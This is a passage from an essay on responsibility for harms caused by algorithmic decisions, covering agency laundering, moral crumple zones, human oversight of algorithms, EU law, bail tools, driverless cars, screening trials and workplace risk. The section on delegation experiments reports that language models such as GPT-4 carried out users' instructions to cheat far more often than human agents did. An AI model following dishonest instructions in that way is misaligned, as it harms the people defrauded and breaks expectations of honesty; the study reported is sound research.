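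When several people share the blame for a harm, it can be spread so thinly that none of them feels it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, propose a way to identify one responsible party anyway. They count someone as responsible for a harm only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, two factories each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and factory B knows what A did. Both dump their pollutant. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would survive, because B might have dumped anyway, and B could not have saved them because A had already killed them. Neither is responsible by this definition. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if it had killed them. Because A could have prevented this gap in responsibility, A is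 responsible for the gap.

A director who buys a scoring program and appoints nobody to check its suspensions is in A's position. She may have been unable to prevent each error herself, but she could have made sure that someone else could. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a fixed number of agents act in turn, once each, and someone breaks the rule, at least one of them is always responsible at some such level. That agent may be a machine, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a human is responsible. People in real organisations also rarely act in a neat sequence in which everyone knows what came before.

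*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the journal that published Sparrow's, raises a different objection to his treatment of the machine. It argues that the case against autonomous weapons depends on an incoherent idea. Either the machine really makes decisions and should be able to answer for them, or the decisions belong to the people behind it and there is no gap in responsibility. Sparrow's example of child soldiers offers an answer to this. They choose enough for themselves that their commanders do not fully control them, but they understand too little to be blamed. The example shows that such a middle position is possible, but not that any software occupies it, and most people would without hesitation blame the commander who armed the children.

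Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are always bad. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks what is lost if nobody is to blame for a harm, provided no wrongdoer escapes. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks a gap can even be welcome. He argues that some choices are wrong whichever way they go, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and that handing them to a machine could spare a doctor lasting guilt.

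Stopping a housing benefit is not a choice of that kind, because the agency can look at the documents. Sparrow wants someone to answer for deaths in war because, he says, grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Similarly, a claimant who cannot pay her rent is owed an explanation, even if nobody deserves punishment. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze separates owing an explanation from deserving punishment. A parent whose child breaks a window apologises, explains and puts things right, although the parent did not throw the ball. Goetze thinks that the makers and users of a system should do the same for its decisions, and should replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain. If they did, and if compensation did not depend on proving fault, the claimant would be harmed much less when nobody could be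 blamed.

### How a gap differs from laundering and misplaced blame

People can also find it useful to claim a gap that does not exist. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a department chair who wants to abolish a subject, has the power to do it, and fears a row. She hands the decision to a committee that she has filled with people who agree with her, and then tells the subject's defenders that the committee decided. Agency laundering is passing one's own decision off in this way, and a machine can serve as well as a committee. By their definition, a person launders her agency if she:

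- is morally responsible for some area of decisions;
- gives a person, process or machine a part in causing the outcomes there;
- credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability;
- thereby hides how much she caused herself; and
- so fails to account properly for what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If a chair sets up a committee because she believes in departmental democracy, and she would accept its answer, then she gives a full account when she says that the committee decided.

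Houston's school district used a company's secret formula to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and in three years it removed between 20 and 25 per cent of those the formula rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores. The district said it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district and other teachers' scores might change. It defended the formula as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but the American Statistical Association had warned that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on pupils' test results. Rubel and colleagues argue that the district chose to dismiss people on poor evidence and justified this by claiming the formula was reliable.

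Rubel and colleagues contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it, and it barred judges from letting the score settle such decisions. This keeps the judge responsible, at least formally, but Rubel and colleagues admit that he may have found his reasons after seeing the score.

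People who had little control can also be blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, except that the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and paid less attention to the designers of the control room and to managers who had tolerated a recurring blockage instead of shutting down the reactor.

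When a self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Even if she deserved some blame, it seems odd that only she faced a criminal charge. Devitt (2022), who writes about military teams of humans and AI systems, argues that an operator is blameworthy only if she understood the situation, could intervene and was free to do so. Whether an operator meets these conditions depends in large part on the organisation she works for.

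The housing case can go in any of these directions, depending on facts about the people involved. In one version, the agency tested the program well, gave its caseworkers enough time, and checked samples of their decisions. The program keeps learning and starts to treat a change in working hours as a sign of fraud. A caseworker reads the file carefully, finds a payslip that seems to support the suspicion, and suspends the payment. The payslip turns out to be the employer's mistake. Because nobody acted badly, this is a responsibility gap.

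Suppose the director has a savings target. She lowers the score at which the software proposes suspension, although an internal test has shown her that most of the extra people it flags are entitled to their money. When she tells the newspapers that an objective system identifies the risky claims, she is engaging in agency laundering. If she then disciplines the caseworker for approving the suspension without reading the documents, when the agency had allowed a minute and a half to read them, the caseworker has become a crumple zone.

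In all three stories, the claimant would see the same letter and missing payment. The director in the second story would have an incentive to describe it as the first. As Rubel and colleagues point out, a manufacturer that blames an injury on the unpredictability of machine learning may be laundering its agency by saying so. An investigator would learn more from the test results, the savings target and the caseworkers' daily quotas than from the program's code.

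### Experiments on delegation and dishonesty

The director in this example knows exactly what she is doing, but experiments suggest that people also behave worse when a machine lets them leave their wishes vague. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Most of the studies used the die-roll task, in which a participant sees the result of a die roll, reports it, and earns more money for a higher number. Honest reports average about 3.5 in the long run, while a participant who cheats as much as possible always reports a six.

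Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it.

| Who reports the roll | What the participant does | Share who stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each number | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | States which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
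| A machine that pursues a goal | Sets a seven-point scale between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

To cheat with the rule-based machine, participants had to write down a lie, such as an instruction to report a two as a six, but with the goal-based machine they only had to turn a dial towards profit. Honesty fell most when participants could get the money without specifying how.

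This is strong evidence that vague instructions invite cheating, but weaker evidence that machines are the cause. In later studies, people wrote free-form instructions for either a language model or a human agent, and the researchers found only some evidence that people asked the model for more dishonesty. A boss who tells a salesman to "hit the number" may get about as much distance from the result as someone who delegates to a machine.

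GPT-4 carried out instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the instructions intended. Both they and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When the instructions called for outright cheating in the die-roll task, GPT-4 complied in 93 per cent of cases and the human agents in 42 per cent. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 61 and 26 per cent. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on cheating in the specific task, added to the user's instructions.

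The models, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, are now well out of date, so the compliance rates may not hold for current systems, and the stakes were small. Even so, more than half of the people asked to cheat did not fully comply, although obeying paid. A welfare director who wants to suspend claimants who are entitled to benefits normally needs staff to do it, and some of them will object, delay or talk to a journalist. If software takes over their work, that obstacle disappears unless someone adds a safeguard to replace it.

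### Whether human oversight solves the problem

The usual remedy is human oversight, which gives a person the duty and the real ability to check, correct or stop a system's decisions. This would seem to restore both the control and the knowledge that blame requires.

Matthias doubted that human supervision could work in many cases. His cancer program was meant for remote areas without a senior pathologist, and if every machine came with an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expected armies to insist on human approval at first and then to drop it, because a weapon that waits for a person will lose to one that doesn't. He added that approval means little if the pilot relies on a computer to tell friend from foe. Something similar happened in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an advanced tracking system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner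 for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two American ships nearby had identified the plane correctly, but their captains did not object because they assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information.

Ben Green made the most detailed case against relying on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they ban fully automated decisions, require that officials keep their discretion, or call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to check an algorithm's decisions. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly can't. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often make its decisions worse or less fair. He thinks such policies do harm because they give officials a reason to adopt faulty systems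 and because they shift the blame for failures onto front-line staff. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before putting the algorithm into use.

Later experiments mostly support his doubts about checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations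 about hiring or lending. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype, but the civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers had tested the civil servants soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and suspected that the scandal had made them more careful. If they are right, the conditions in which people check advice matter a great deal.

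Oversight can also look effective when it isn't. Suppose the housing program proposes 1,000 suspensions, of which 200 are wrong. Caseworkers overturn 50 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 40 of the right ones. The agency can truthfully announce that its staff overruled the computer 90 times, even though 150 people still lose money they are owed. To find out whether the checking works, the agency would have to plant cases with known answers among the real ones and count how many errors the caseworkers catch.

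### European law on automated decisions

European law also relies on human involvement, but its courts have begun to examine whether that involvement is more than a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

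The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, since an organisation can add a human who approves everything. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, relied on a variation of this when a woman whom a lender had refused asked how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, kept the details as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this responsibility gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the law's protection would be incomplete, because the scorer would have no duty to explain the score and the lender would be unable to.

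In February 2025 the court ruled on what the answer must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how they had led to the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

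These rulings would only partly help the housing claimant. If her country has a law that authorises automated benefit decisions, the agency may use the exception. If a caseworker takes part, the agency can argue that the decision is not solely automated. She would then have to show that the caseworker approved it without real review, and to do that she would need to know about the 96 seconds.

The EU's AI Act regulates how people check algorithms' decisions. It classes systems that assess people for jobs, credit or public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice when something is going wrong, override the output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to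 people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A caseworker with three hundred files a day would have a good argument that her agency had not done so, but she cannot make it yet. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

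## When delegating to an algorithm is the better choice

A right to have a person look at a case is worth much less if that person decides worse than the software would. The argument for delegation starts from this possibility:

1. People are entitled to a reasonable effort to get consequential decisions about them right.
2. For some decisions, an algorithm makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the officials or doctors who would otherwise decide.
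3. An institution that could use the algorithm at reasonable cost, and refuses to, therefore exposes people to mistakes it could have prevented, and may wrong them by doing so.

Even people who want strict limits on delegation accept much of this. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that some decisions must stay with humans, but also that a government fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

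An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials may still harm different people. A program that cuts an agency's mistakes from 8,000 to 5,000 could misjudge 2,000 claimants whom officials would have judged correctly. The agency can tell them that nobody knew in advance whom the program would misjudge and that it lowered everyone's chance of a mistake, which is a good answer if it is true. But if the program raised the risk for people with irregular working hours while lowering it for everyone else, those people can fairly object that they were made worse off for other people's benefit.

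### Bail decisions

Much of the research on the second premise concerns bail, because a bail decision is mostly a prediction. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and in many places the judge may legally consider only whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on past cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The program could have reduced crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime.

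In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that the judges' mistakes followed a pattern. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people arrested for something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

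The gains are simulated because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, which arises because the data come from the decisions that the new system is meant to improve. A jailed man may be more dangerous than released men of the same age with the same record if the judge jailed him because of something the records leave out, such as a threat he made in court. If the simulation then assumes he would have behaved like them, a program that recommended releasing him will look better than it is.

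Kleinberg and colleagues could partly solve this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, which made the judges' caseloads similar. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can let the program choose the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. They know how all of these people behaved. This method doesn't cover the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed, so the researchers had to try a range of assumptions about how people like them would have behaved.

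The results have been much less impressive when real judges received scores. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that covered 1,891 first arrests. In about half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula that uses age and criminal history. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75 per cent of these cases, and in 70 per cent of those where the judge did not see it. The judge made mistakes at about the same rate with and without the recommendation. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide alone, mainly because more people who would have behaved well without cash bail would have had to post it.

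This doesn't refute the simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model from local data, whereas most courts use simple points systems, and the results of a weak tool don't show whether a good one would help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that if one defendant goes on to offend and another does not, such pretrial tools give the first a higher score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

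Judges can also make worse decisions by overriding an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city whose judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants. The overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than random choice.

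The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They had no more experience than their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, addiction and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court could therefore get better results by finding out whose overrides help than by banning overrides or allowing every judge to make them. Few courts have done this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

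### Driverless cars and breast screening

The evidence is clearer when the outcome becomes known regardless of who or what makes the decision. People can count a car's crashes whether a human or a computer was driving, and a cancer that a screening programme misses usually causes symptoms later.

The best independent evidence on driverless cars comes from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund. It covers 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, while human drivers often failed to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and publishes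 its mileage. Waymo has also published its own comparison, which runs to June 2026 and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive.

In medicine, the strongest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest with the software's help. Hernström and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) reported how many cancers each method found, and Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026) reported how many appeared before the next screening.

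| Outcome | With the AI system | Comparison group | Difference | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would report to police, 2021–24 | 64 in 50 million miles | 900,509 in 222 billion miles | 68% fewer | 60–76% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 | About 183 in 271 million miles | About 1,024 expected from human drivers | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death, to June 2026 | About 3 in 271 million miles | About 58 expected from human drivers | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
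| Breast cancers found at screening | 338 in 53,043 women | 262 in 52,872 women | 29% more | 9–51% more |
| Breast cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 in 53,043 women | 93 in 52,872 women | 12% fewer | 35% fewer to 18% more |

The ranges for driving are based on the number of Waymo crashes and account for chance but not for other uncertainties, such as how many injuries human drivers fail to report.

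Waymo's advantage over human drivers is too large for chance to explain, but it varies by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had only about 555,000 miles of data. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence.

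The injury figures make Waymo's driving look somewhat better than it is, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 per cent of crashes in driverless operation involved a car without passengers. Jang also found that 66 per cent of human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with 28 per cent of driverless cars' crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when the car had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. The human average also includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since American drivers cause roughly one per 80 million miles.

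Jang's study also covers companies that do not publish their mileage, because it compares types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This suggests that driverless cars are good at avoiding at least one common kind of crash, though most of the cars in the study belonged to Waymo.

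On the streets where Waymo operates, these flaws do not come close to outweighing its safety advantage over ordinary human drivers. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the number of deaths human drivers cause. Keeping Waymo's cars off those streets would also lead to injuries, although nobody could tell which of the injured would otherwise have been safe.

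The screening trial supports a more limited kind of delegation, in which a radiologist still looks at every scan and the software decides only which scans need a second radiologist. Detecting more cancers would not be enough to justify this, since some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. The number of cancers that come to light after screening matters more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20 per cent in that number would be acceptable, and the whole range of estimates falls below that limit. The trial therefore showed that the new method was not unacceptably worse at preventing missed cancers, but not that it was better. It also reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, which matters in a country that is short of them.

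Evidence for leaving diagnosis to software alone is weaker. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent on a sample of them. But the doctors could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they could at work, and the researchers did not test the system on real patients.

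### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A more accurate algorithm can still leave more people with the wrong decision if its mistakes are harder to correct. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 claims. Its officials decide 8 per cent of them wrongly, and appeals correct half of those mistakes, which leaves 4,000 wrong decisions. An algorithm would decide only 5 per cent wrongly, but appeals would correct only a tenth of its mistakes, which would leave 4,500. Appeals might correct so few because claimants could not find out why the algorithm refused them, or because the staff who heard appeals trusted it too much.

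| | Officials | Algorithm, poor appeals | Algorithm, good appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions at first | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Corrected on appeal | 4,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 4,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 |

The number that remain is:

claims × error rate × (1 − share of errors corrected)

If appeals corrected a fifth of the algorithm's mistakes, it would leave as many people with the wrong decision as the officials do. If appeals corrected half, as they do for officials, it would leave 1,500 fewer. An agency with a more accurate program may therefore gain more by spending money on its appeals office than on improving the program further.

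Counting only the final decisions, however, favours the officials, because it ignores the harm people suffer before their appeals succeed. Appeals corrected 4,000 of the officials' mistakes, but those 4,000 people went without their money in the meantime, compared with only 500 under the algorithm and its poor appeals. If a temporary loss is a fraction *w* as bad as a permanent one, the total harm is 4,000 + 4,000*w* with officials and 4,500 + 500*w* with the algorithm. The officials do less harm only if *w* is below one seventh. A two-month wait for a refund might meet that condition for a claimant with savings, but the loss is clearly worse than that for a woman who loses her home before her appeal succeeds.

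These sums also treat all mistakes as equally serious and ignore who suffers them, although one group may bear far more than its share.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Some writers think that no level of accuracy could justify delegating certain decisions. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which set rules, from derivative decisions, which apply them. A sport's governing body makes original decisions, and a referee makes derivative ones. In another example, a nurse follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain near the back of the queue, because patients like her rarely have heart problems. The woman has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were bad, the people who wrote them are to blame, not the nurse.

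A computer could take the nurse's place without changing who was responsible, but Alrawashdeh thinks it should never write the guidelines. On this view, only someone who understands moral reasons can wrong another person, and a computer without consciousness or feelings cannot understand what is bad about pain or death. Saying that the computer had wronged the patient would make almost as little sense as accusing her heart attack of violating her rights, so she would have nobody to confront.

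This view permits a great deal of delegation. A housing agency could let software decide individual claims as long as a person had chosen the rule, and a court could perhaps do the same with bail, since Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative. The distinction is harder to apply to a program that learns from data. Such a program works out from past cases how much a change in working hours should count against a claimant, so no official has decided it. A director could adopt the result as her own rule and accept responsibility for it, but hardly in good faith if she does not know what the rule is.

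Engin and colleagues propose a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. Bail, welfare and child protection provide examples. They argue that a human must take part in making these decisions, not merely supervise the process or review the result later, because the public must be able to trace the government's authority to someone it can punish or remove. This argument does not assume that machines decide badly, so it would still apply if they became more accurate.

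Engin and colleagues accept that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They say this improves decisions but does not make anyone accountable for them. They reject the argument that software only carries out decisions its designers made, because in these cases the designers could not have foreseen everything that matters. They also reject the idea of having a second AI system check the first, because somebody would still have to answer for the second.

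An accountable person may not need to take part in each decision, though. Engin and colleagues themselves describe an older system in which a minister answered to parliament for everything done under her authority, which must have included thousands of decisions she never saw. A minister could answer for a program's decisions in the same way, and lose her job over them. In the older system a civil servant used some judgement in each case, but a caseworker with 96 seconds for each file uses very little, so her presence alone cannot be what makes the decision legitimate.

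Keeping people in charge can also harm claimants. In the example with good appeals, it would leave 1,500 more of them with the wrong decision. Defenders of a non-delegable core need to explain why those people should accept a wrong decision so that a human can make it. The rule would do less harm if it applied only to decisions against someone. Medicare's WISeR programme already works this way: software can approve a treatment, but a clinician must confirm a refusal. A patient whose request is approved has little need of a person to hold responsible.

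### Tests from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may develop aims of their own. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law to suggest how people might delegate parts of AI regulation to AI systems. The paper's tests for delegation are also useful for a benefits agency, and most of them set conditions on delegation instead of forbidding it.

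When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. By analogy, an instruction to save money would be too vague for a benefits program. An instruction to find overpayments while wrongly suspending no more than one in a hundred entitled claimants would be much better, because an auditor could check compliance. Congress must also delegate explicitly on questions of major importance, which suggests an agency should not automate an entire benefits system on its own initiative.

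Agencies must give their true reasons for a decision, and courts reject justifications that officials invent afterwards. This standard would be hard to meet with some AI systems, because they can produce plausible explanations that do not describe how they reached their scores. Agencies must also publish many proposed rules and consider the public's comments. If Australia had done this properly before it introduced Robodebt, people with irregular earnings could have explained what was wrong with averaging their income over a year.

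Caputo allows that people should keep some matters under close control, such as the military use of autonomous AI. But the general approach is to ask what an agency is delegating, under what instructions and with what chance of correction. Unlike a fixed list of forbidden decisions, this approach allows the answer to change when a system or its appeals process improves. It depends on courts and legislatures being willing to enforce the conditions.

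American courts already consider how much harm a wrong decision does before anyone corrects it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people who depend on welfare may be unable to buy food or pay rent while they wait for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it weighed what a person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and their cost to the government, and allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. A housing agency that followed *Goldberg* could use software to choose which claims to examine, but it could not stop a recipient's payments until someone had heard their side.

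## When it is permissible to let people do dangerous work

An institution can know that a policy will harm some people without knowing whom, and employers faced this problem long before benefits agencies did. Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A logging company imposes a risk on every logger it hires, including those who retire in good health. In a report for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, Peter Dorman and Leslie Boden write that injuries at work killed 5,250 people in the United States in 2018, or about 35 per million full-time workers. Loggers died at 28 times the average rate, which is roughly one logger in 1,000 each year. A company that employs 1,000 loggers for ten years should therefore expect about ten of them to die from injuries at work.

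Nobody thinks the company could pick ten people and kill them for the timber. Yet most people accept logging, so something about how these deaths come about must matter. The loggers agreed to the work, the company paid them and perhaps took precautions, and other people need wood. Philosophers and economists disagree about which of these facts make the risk acceptable. (Dangers to outsiders, who never took the job, are a separate problem.)

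### Whether consent is enough

On the simplest view, a competent adult who understands a danger may agree to it, and nobody else has grounds to object. Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, attributes this view to the economist Benjamin Powell and the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who have mostly written about sweatshops, factories in poor countries with low pay and bad conditions. Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues as follows:

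1. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, though from very few options.
2. Their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the job to anything else open to them.
3. Taking the job away would therefore probably harm them.
4. Their choice is also free enough that taking the job away would violate their autonomy.
5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to harm people or violate their autonomy.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to take away the option of sweatshop work.

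The argument holds even for choices that people make under pressure. If a robber demands a man's money or his life, a bystander who thinks death better than dishonour and stops the man from handing over his wallet wrongs him further. But the man's choice doesn't excuse the robber. Zwolinski accepts this, and claims only that a worker's consent gives governments and boycotters a reason not to interfere, not that it makes the employer's conduct permissible.

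One could reach that stronger conclusion by adding that if a company may refuse to hire anyone, it cannot be morally worse for it to hire people on terms that benefit both sides. Zwolinski calls this the non-worseness claim, and *Global Labor Justice and the Limits of Economic Analysis* (Preiss 2015) challenges it. The claim seems doubtful. A man may decline to take anyone sailing, but if he takes a passenger, he should carry a life jacket for her, even if she would have come without one.

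Powell would reply that workers pay for safer conditions through lower wages. In an essay for Econlib, he argues that a firm won't spend more on a worker than the worker earns for it, say $2.50 an hour, and must offer more than the worker's next best option. It makes no difference to the firm whether the money goes on wages or ventilation, but a very poor worker wants nearly all of it in wages. If a law requires better ventilation, he concludes, the firm will cut pay or jobs. Clark and Powell (2013), in *Sweatshop Working Conditions and Employee Welfare*, surveyed workers at two firms that campaigners had accused of running sweatshops, and found that the mix of pay and conditions reflected the workers' preferences.

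Two firms are a small sample, and the reasoning also has a gap. Suppose the worker who brings in $2.50 an hour costs the firm $1.50. The firm could spend another 50 cents an hour on her safety without cutting her wages and still profit from employing her. The theory doesn't establish how often firms can afford this, which is a factual question.

Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Workplace Pollution*, objects that many workers who appear to consent have neither real alternatives nor adequate information. She writes that absentee corporations in Appalachia controlled 80 per cent of the land and mineral rights, along with the only jobs. A coal miner there could have known every danger and earned good wages, yet still have had little choice but to take the job or leave the region. Zwolinski could answer that closing the mine would leave the miner worse off. That is true, but it is also a reason to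 expect more of the mine's owners, because the miner can't put pressure on them by leaving.

Shrader-Frechette's (2007) evidence about what workers know of their risks is harder to answer. At the Mound nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, a contractor left samples from workers unanalysed between 1991 and 1994. When it tested them, it found that 15 of 31 workers had been contaminated with radioactive actinium, and it kept this from the Department of Energy for another nine months. American rules allow nuclear workers up to 5,000 millirems of radiation a year, compared with 100 for members of the public, partly on the theory that workers accept the extra risk in return for pay. She calculates that the legal limits allow one additional cancer death a year for every 400 workers. Because each limit covers a single source or type of exposure, workers typically don't know their total risk.

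Economists who defend hazard pay agree that workers' ignorance of the risks is a serious problem. W. Kip Viscusi, the best known of them, treats it as the most obvious way the market for dangerous work can fail, and recommends telling workers more. That would have helped at Mound, but it would not have given the Appalachian miner another employer.

### How hazard pay puts a price on a life

Hazard pay is extra wages for accepting a more dangerous job. Adam Smith argued that if two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, nobody will take the dangerous one unless it pays more. The premium should also make work safer, because an employer that removes a danger no longer has to pay people to face it.

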